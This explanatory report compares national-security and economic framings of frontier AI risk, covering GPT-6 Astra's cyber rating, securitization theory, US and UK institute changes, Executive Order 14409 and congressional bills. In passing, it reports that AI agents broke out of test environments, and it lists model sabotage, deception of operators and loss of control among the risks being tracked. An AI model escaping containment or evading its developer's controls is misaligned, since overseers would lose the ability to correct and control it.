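# National-security and economic framings of frontier AI risk

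## What it means to treat AI as a security risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A security framing describes a risk as a threat that calls for security agencies or exceptional measures. Governments and the companies that build frontier models mostly describe the gravest risks from them as threats to the nation or to public safety: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear danger, military use, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. People also fear that AI will eliminate jobs and widen inequality. If governments address those risks, they do so through other departments and under other laws. Adopting a security framing is partly a choice, since a single model can pose both security and economic risks.

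### One model, two descriptions

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability it labels Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. Critical is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy document called the Preparedness Framework, and Astra is the first model it has rated Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) listed the cyber rating first among the things to know about the launch. Only a small group of trusted testers received the strongest cyber capabilities, as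 Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI also sells Astra as a tool for office workers. Its page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, advertises a model "built for all the work businesses need to get done". Astra operates the same applications that employees use, and early customers used it to spot discrepancies in financial statements and produce slide decks. In a demonstration that Axios described, it formatted a legal contract. OpenAI does not call the model a replacement for bookkeepers or paralegals, but an employer can easily compare the price of a finished task with a wage. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that customers should look at the price per task. OpenAI published a formal finding on Astra's danger to computer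 networks, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work.

Each description brings in a different part of government. In the United States, a tool that can break into well-protected systems is a matter for the National Security Agency and for the Department of Homeland Security, which contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists all three among the bodies that the security framing has drawn into AI. They are funded from defence and homeland-security budgets, and the laws most readily available to them are those on computer crime and export control. A tool that can do an accountant's work is a matter for the Department of Labor, whose instruments are unemployment insurance, retraining grants and the federal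 law requiring larger employers to give sixty days' notice of mass layoffs. None of these lets an official hold back a model, whereas export controls can stop a sale abroad.

The two descriptions also conflict within the product, because precautions against hackers may disrupt ordinary users' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse and slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may have to review the flagged action, while for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

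### The basic terms

Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of an AI system by a person, group or state. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. OpenAI reports strengthening Astra's protections against both misuse and unauthorized actions by the model itself. An unauthorized action that an operator can halt at once is a fault rather than a loss of control.

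Much of the argument about AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is about uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats information found in a good library gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large, sudden harm, which recent laws define by numbers of casualties or dollars of damage. This report uses "economic concerns" to mean harm to workers and households through job loss, lower pay, inequality or concentrated ownership. Displacement, the economic concern most people have in mind, is the loss of work because AI takes over tasks that people were paid to do. It could cost more in total than a large cyberattack and still not count as a catastrophe, because it would happen gradually,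 over years and one employer at a time.

Safety and security also differ, at least in English. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, commented on Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The group wrote that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. Aviation, for example, has safety rules for engines that might fail and security checks for passengers who might attack. The group objected that a body concerned only with harms that have a clear perpetrator would miss AI systems that malfunction in power grids or financial markets, and compared this to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the condition of the aeroplane. Governments often list loss of control among the security risks, even though there may be no attacker. Job loss has no attacker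 either, since an employer who buys software to cut costs breaks no law and intends no harm.

### Economic security and harm to workers

Governments readily treat some economic questions as security questions, but these don't normally include workers' losses. "Economic security" and "competitiveness" normally refer to a country's position relative to other countries, such as whether its firms lead, whether it depends on a rival for advanced chips, and whether a rival can copy its best models.

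Scholars of international relations have long separated "high politics", meaning national security and survival, from "low politics", meaning trade, technical cooperation and welfare. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025), a single-author preprint, applies this distinction to advanced AI and follows recent work that treats the boundary as one political actors draw themselves. Max's examples of governments imposing strategic logic on commerce are export controls, investment restrictions and visa rules for skilled workers. Max also cites the realist theorist Kenneth Waltz, who thought the distinction misplaced because states use economic means for military ends and military means for economic ends.

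Waltz's point holds for chips and for access to models, but it is of little use for understanding job losses. Suppose an accounting firm uses Astra to do the work of half its junior staff, who then lose their jobs. National output per worker rises, the country looks more competitive, and an official in charge of economic security would count that as a gain. Because the same event can be an economic gain for the country and an economic loss for workers, "economic concerns" here never means competition between countries.

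### Securitization theory

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known form in *Security* (1998). Their approach is called the Copenhagen School because Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Specialists at the time were debating whether "security" should keep meaning military defence or expand to include poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen scholars accepted that security issues can arise in five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), but still counted an issue as one of security only if survival was at stake. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they worried that careless widening would put the state at the centre of every problem and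 encourage excessive responses. They therefore studied how people turn an issue into a matter of survival.

In their account, this happens through a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something, like a promise or the naming of a ship. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community comes to share the view that something is "an existential threat to a valued referent object" and that it calls for urgent, exceptional measures. The definition has five parts.

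The securitizing actor makes the claim and is usually someone with authority, such as a minister, a general or a recognised expert. The referent object is whatever the actor says is in danger and entitled to survive. It is often the state, but in the economic sector it might be the whole economy or a particular industry, and in the environmental sector the climate or a single species. The threat is what the actor says endangers the referent object. The exceptional measure is an action, such as secrecy, special powers or force, that the threat supposedly justifies and ordinary procedure would not allow. The audience has to accept the claim, and until it does, the actor has made only a "securitizing move". E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* reduces the analysis to asking security for whom, from what and by whom.

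The scheme partly fits Astra. OpenAI is the actor, the owners of well-protected computer systems are the party in danger, and the threat is an attacker using the model, or the model acting beyond its instructions. The measures are restricted access and extra safeguards. But a company that applies its own written policy to its own product is still acting within normal politics, so under the strict 1998 definition the announcement is at most a securitizing move. A government that seized or classified the model would come much closer to full securitization.

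The audience is the weakest part of the theory. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, points out that the founders required only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and never settled how a researcher would detect that. There may also be several audiences with different powers. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was what he needed. The same split could occur with AI. A legislature might grant security powers that few voters asked for, or voters might fear for years that they will lose their jobs without any official treating this as an emergency.

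A successful security claim does not show whether the danger is real. *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with George W. Bush's false claim that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, which persuaded a majority of Americans. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking observes, but only terrorism has brought emergency powers, and terrorism is still a real danger. Wæver, quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, calls "securityness" "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". Finding out whether Astra can break into a hospital network requires test results, and securitization theory does not help with that. A failed security claim does not prove safety either. Some critics of the Copenhagen School argue that climate change is so dire that governments ought to securitize it to mobilise enough money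 and effort.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

The 1998 theory describes a jump from normal politics to emergency. Much official writing about AI falls between the two because it uses the language of national security while proposing reports, tests and standards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells address this with a three-part scheme borrowed from research on climate adaptation. The last two rows of the table contain invented claims, one about cyberattacks and one about jobs.

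| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What it justifies | Exceptional measures such as secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |
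| A cyber claim | "A rival state will use AI to black out our cities" | "Capable models may make large attacks easier, so developers must test them" | "Stricter software liability is worth its cost to firms" |
| A jobs claim | "Mass unemployment will bring down the republic" | "Rapid displacement could strain the welfare system, so we need reserves" | "A levy on automation should pay for retraining" |

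As the bottom row suggests, job loss does not have to be in the right-hand column. A speaker could present it as a threat to the nation's survival, but it would become a security issue only if the audience accepted that claim.

The boundaries are blurred even in the paper's own examples. It classes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as risk language because the order singles AI out from other risks and names national security as the thing to protect. But it also notes that one of the order's main requirements, that developers of large models report their training and test results, could pass as ordinary politics, since drug makers and aircraft makers face similar rules. According to the paper, government registration and control of every AI system above a certain capability would probably require a security claim to succeed first.

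### What 25 American texts contain

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested the scheme on 25 texts produced or published in the United States. The texts came from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations (with some individual experts), and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). For the government texts, they searched the websites of executive departments and took documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They tagged passages with thirty codes in Atlas.ti, a text-analysis program. They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added more after a first reading of the texts. They counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

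The most frequent code was "security", with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457) and "threat" (383). "Adversary", the code closest to the idea of an enemy, occurred 255 times. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, but with "threat" only 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. Writers tended to discuss rules when they had a risk in mind and armed forces when they had an enemy in mind.

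The contrast is sharpest between two official documents. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, mentions China 696 times, and "militarization" accounts for 10.67% of its codings, compared with 3.34% for "regulation". In Biden's order, "militarization" accounts for 1.60% and "regulation" for 20.32%. The researchers attributed this difference mainly to the bodies' different mandates. They also found that threat language clustered in Donald Trump's first term and risk language under Biden, but called the evidence for a party difference inconclusive. Two of the 25 texts used no security language at all. Most of the scientific groups wanted to protect humanity rather than the nation, a pattern that scholars call macrosecuritization.

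These figures cannot show that security dominates official talk about AI, because the paper uses government documents chosen for discussing security or risk, which made a high count for "security" close to guaranteed. None of the nine codes with published totals concerns work, wages or inequality, but a code list that started from security theory was unlikely to include one that did. The paper reports no check of whether a second coder working separately would have tagged the passages the same way. Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research, and they favour risk language over threat language as policy. The paper is best read as showing that the two kinds of language can be told apart in real documents and appear alongside different themes.

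It is also dated, since it was submitted in November 2024, before Trump's second term and nearly two years before OpenAI rated a model Critical. Its sample of 25 texts is small too. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, a discourse study that also uses securitization theory, covers 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025. One of the three main patterns it finds is AI as an opportunity for human development and economic growth.

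In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms occur near one another in official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They scored each term by its links to other well-connected terms. The highest-scoring terms in the American texts were education (0.437), employment and finance (0.401 each), justice (0.385) and health (0.357), and the terms closest to "safety" were the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability".

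This evidence places employment near the centre of American AI policy language, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that Washington discusses AI only in terms of security. It is weaker evidence of concern about job loss. Guo and Zhang read the list as a set of sectors in which agencies manage the risks of automated systems, and "privacy" and "right" also rank high in the same network. In this context, "employment" probably refers in large part to software that screens job applicants and whether it treats them fairly. An agency can regulate that software closely without having a plan for applicants if the jobs themselves disappear.

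## How governments moved AI risk into security institutions

In autumn 2023, the British and American governments discussed weapons, discrimination and jobs as parts of a single AI agenda. Over the next three years, both gave the testing of frontier models a national-security purpose. Britain narrowed the remit of an existing institute, which stayed inside its science ministry. The United States went further and gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic-intelligence service, the power to decide which models need special handling.

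### The broad agenda of 2023

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration. The signatories were most worried about the risks frontier models might pose in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the matters governments had to address. The declaration mentioned employment only as one of the areas of daily life in which people already used AI. *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the British government published before the summit, was broader and included labour-market disruption among the societal harms.

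Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave Britain's new AI Safety Institute a similarly wide remit. He said it would explore risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit, and it assigned work to much of the federal government. Besides the reporting rule for developers of large models, it ordered a study of whether AI could help people make CBRN weapons. The Secretary of Labor had to report on how well federal programmes could support workers displaced by AI and write principles for employers. Other sections dealt with discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice.

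Even when the American agenda was at its broadest, only its security provisions bound AI developers. Biden used a defence-production law from the Korean War to make companies report their test results, but he asked only for studies and voluntary guidance on displaced workers.

### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also kept loss of control within the remit, reasoning that risks might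 come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech. He said his department was dealing with those matters through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Job loss does not appear in the letter.

According to the letter, the institute would work with parts of government including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national-security community. A new criminal misuse team would do research directly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

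Critics immediately objected to what Kyle had left out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the change downgraded ethical considerations and warned that it could leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

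Kyle had insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and he was partly right, because its remit already included crime and security. But the institute had also covered AI's wider effects on society. The letter named other programmes, which partly answered Birtwistle's question, but a fund for research on fairness is a weak substitute for a public body with the staff and access to test frontier models.

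### The American institute drops "safety"

The United States had set up its own AI Safety Institute soon after Biden's order. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. On 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

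Lutnick made the centre the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden access points and covert influence in foreign AI systems. He presented the change as relief from regulation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and rules. Kyle had presented the British change as a way to take serious risks more seriously. The two ministers listed similar harms despite their different political aims.

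The American institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it examine their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not require the government to publish anything about its testing or cover every frontier developer. The briefing describes a shift under Trump from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. "Security" here means protecting the technology, whereas Kyle mostly used the word for protecting the public from AI. Trump's main order on frontier models combined both aims.

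### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), commits the government to strengthening public and private computer systems against attack and to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The process for developers of frontier models has five steps.

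1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of the cyber capabilities of AI models. They consult several White House officials and NIST.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and the White House advisers on cybersecurity and science.
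4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders can use the model early to find and repair weaknesses.

The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. Developers choose whether to take part. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or advance approval for a new model.

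The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps decide which repairs should go out first. Participation by AI companies and infrastructure operators is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request. It also warned that a central store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers.

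The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order contains no biological, nuclear or labour test. A model that could help design a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. The order does not mention the Department of Labor, or the Departments of Energy and Health, which hold much of the government's expertise on nuclear weapons and disease. The closest it comes to an employment provision is an instruction to the government's personnel office to recruit more cybersecurity specialists.

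Three days later Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, which told the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA, which judges how dangerous frontier models are, is therefore also one of the agencies ordered to adopt them quickly. Adopting the models could help its experts understand them better, but it also gives the agency an interest in them beyond their safety.

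### Carrying out the order

The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August 2026, but the government has disclosed little about either. The plan called for secrecy around the benchmark, but the order does not classify the framework, which developers are supposed to use. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the administration under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain "the framework", apparently the one drawn up under the order.

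Without the criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell how voluntary the system is. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, claimed in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The best-documented case does not support so strong a claim. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Congressional Research Service also says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and distinguishes this from the approach in the order.

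The two approaches can coexist legally. Trump's ban on licensing means only that this part of the order creates no power to license. Officials keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export laws. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing therefore has to consider that the government may have other ways to stop it.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned publicly that models capable of serious cyber exploitation would soon be widely available. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, according to an opinion article by a former intelligence official in The Cipher Brief. They were concerned that a person without expertise could direct a complicated intrusion that once required a trained team. This would put hospitals, water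 and power companies, small banks and ports within reach of criminal groups as well as powerful states.

The five countries' cyber agencies have published joint advisories for years, including one in May 2023 on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The former official therefore overstated the novelty of the June warning, which they took as a sign of how serious the matter was because they could not recall an earlier joint public warning from the five partners. The warning was notable because the agencies agreed on a short timetable for a general technology, while such advisories usually describe a particular attacker or flaw.

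The Cipher Brief adds that outside experts did not regard the models as a wholly new kind of threat. The agencies recommended faster software fixes and tighter access controls, which are familiar measures that help whichever model an attacker has and require no special powers over AI developers. In securitization theory's terms, the agencies used the language of threat but mostly asked for competent, ordinary administration.

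### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn 2026, several AI agents had broken out of their test environments, and politicians were demanding a response. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The name follows his 29 September order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, as explained in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

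Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the AI "Super Intelligence Force". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and the former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

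The Labor Department is neither one of the four leaders nor among the members and partner agencies that Hindustan Times lists, although the White House has released few details and the full membership may be wider. Kupor's office manages federal employees and has no responsibility for private-sector workers. The leadership does extend beyond security bodies, since the FTC protects consumers and enforces competition law.

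The force's reported charter is also broader than Executive Order 14409. It covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity, which the June order left out. The force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Financial Express describes a review of existing incident-reporting systems, with recommendations that rely on existing legal powers.

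Trump said the force would keep the United States ahead in AI and "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". Those interests could include their jobs, but Clayton described the force's purpose in terms of rivalry. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). In the same article, the news agency AFP reported that voters were pressing lawmakers to slow AI down because they feared it would displace workers.

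Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* relays a *Washington Post* report that the intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. Their influence thus comes partly from their own lobbying inside government. They also had relevant skills, since few civilian agencies can test whether a model can break into a defended network.

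### Congress writes security categories into bills

Members of Congress have proposed a series of bills that would require testing that is now voluntary. Some of the earlier ones covered both labour and security, which shows that legislators can include effects on work in a security test. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill's opening findings list "healthy labor and other markets" among the things at risk, alongside national security and civil liberties. Blumenthal said a federal body should examine models for threats to labour markets as well as infrastructure.

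In June 2026, a House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed safety audits and incident reports for frontier models. It would also have made companies disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Through these disclosures, the government would have learned about displacement but gained no power over the models that caused it. In July, the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. A summary from Trahan's office (2026) describes duties to report critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

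In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a narrower bill. According to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they discussed a "duty of care" requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send in government auditors. They also considered letting the government block an unsafe model, subject to appeal in federal court, and stopping states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and Thune of the "more consequential threats". Such phrases make agreement easier but leave open who decides which risks are the greatest. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI bill.

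Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and the government and outside experts would test those models continuously. These harms are cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control and agents that escape from test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell also proposed a direct line to China for emergencies, modelled on the Cold War "red phone".

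Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework includes money for worker training, and human oversight when AI influences decisions about employment, health care or credit. It does not provide for testing a model's likely effect on jobs. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide said that testing for biological and nuclear weapons risks might need national-security experts, while outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators.

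It is still unsettled how binding Cantwell's standards would be. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, welcomed the reliance on NIST because its standards are usually voluntary. But Cantwell's aide said that violations could bring civil or even criminal penalties, so she may intend something stricter than what Cato welcomed.

Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft, which would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would leave over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or cause damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order blocking the model, and CNA reports that the draft forbids any other department or official to suspend one. That clause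 would rule out another suspension like the one Anthropic went through in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The most direct challenge to Trump's voluntary system is the American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace a government review.

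*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper that circulated in Washington in November, goes furthest in treating AI as a weapon. It does not carry the name of any senator, party or organisation, so it should not be read as the position of one. It proposes a public scale of AI hazards, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do in banks, and review safeguards during model development. The military would have to test AI systems as strictly as other weapons, and contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

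The nuclear comparison explains why the scale has few categories. An inspector can sort nuclear facilities by how much dangerous material they hold and require matching protections. A similar scale might work for a model's ability to attack computer networks. It would not work well for job displacement, because the number of jobs lost depends on how thousands of employers use a model, and the developer could not contain that harm with better security or testing.

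| Proposal, 2026 | Harms covered by the review | Who would review models | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Cyberattack | NSA, with other agencies | No |
| Cantwell's framework (October) | Cyberattack, chemical and biological threats, loss of control | Government, outside testers and auditors | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes |
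| American AI Security Act (November) | Cyberattack, chemical, biological and radiological weapons | NSA | Yes |
| Unsigned framework (November) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control | Federal examiners inside companies | Yes |

These proposals differ on whether to use compulsion and on which agency should be in charge. Their lists of harms are much more similar, and none includes job loss.

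Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and a spokeswoman for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, promised legislation on risks to "our national security, workers, and consumers". Whether Congress handles those subjects together depends partly on which committees take them up. Congress sent the American AI Security Act to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence, but not to the labour committee. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to consider AI as a whole, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee because AI affects so many parts of life. Cruz said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense".

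Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Without such a panel, most of the members who write rules for frontier models will not be responsible for unemployment and training.

### China and Canada

China's government has defined AI security risks differently. In September 2024, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers cyberattacks and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it also warns that AI could change traditional views of employment, childbearing and education and so disturb the social order. This fits the link between security and stability that Guo and Zhang found in Chinese policy texts. The framework includes work in a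 security document, but its stated concern is public order, which a government can keep without replacing lost wages.

Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but it placed its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, in its industry department. A package of AI spending in that year's federal budget gave C$50 million to the institute and another C$50 million to retraining for workers in sectors that AI might disrupt. The retraining money went through the employment department's existing programme, and the institute received no task concerning jobs.

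## How laws and company safety policies decide which harms count

Most American laws and bills on frontier AI use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. California enacted it in September 2025, New York adopted it, and members of Congress have since used it in bills. Much of the approach came from AI companies' existing safety policies, which named the dangers the companies would test for. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

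### From threat scenario to safeguard

A company safety policy links a feared event, such as criminals using AI to attack hospitals, to something the company can test.

1. Staff write a threat scenario, which describes who might cause severe harm and how. Here, a gang without skilled hackers shuts down a hospital network and demands a ransom.
2. They name the capability that the gang lacks and a model might supply, such as finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system and working out how to exploit it.
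3. They choose a test. They might set the model loose on a practice network and count how often it breaks in.
4. They set a threshold, the level of performance at which the company will assume that the model has the dangerous capability.
5. They attach safeguards to the threshold. These can include filters on requests, limits on who may use the model, and better protection of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it.

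In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals to governments, Anthropic (2026) wants developers to publish a report every six months on the threat scenarios they track, how their models' observed capabilities match each scenario, and which safeguards address it.

California's AI law, SB 53, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them and apply safeguards. They must also review the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Each company sets its own thresholds, rather than using ones set by the state, and is then legally required to follow the policy it has published.

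The early steps of this process are fairly easy to apply to job loss. The scenario could be that accounting firms replace their bookkeepers with software, and a relevant test already exists in OpenAI's GDPval, which gives models tasks from 44 occupations. Setting a threshold is harder, because no particular score marks the point at which a useful assistant becomes harmful. Designing safeguards is harder still. A developer can train a model to refuse to write malicious code, but training it to refuse bookkeeping would block work that its customers pay for.

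### What the companies track

The table lists the categories for which three leading developers set capability thresholds, with the edition of each policy.

| Company | Policy | Categories with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a model; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
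| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control |

All three policies cover automated AI research, although it harms nobody directly. The companies track it because a model that can do the work of AI researchers could make every other listed danger arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone can prepare safeguards.

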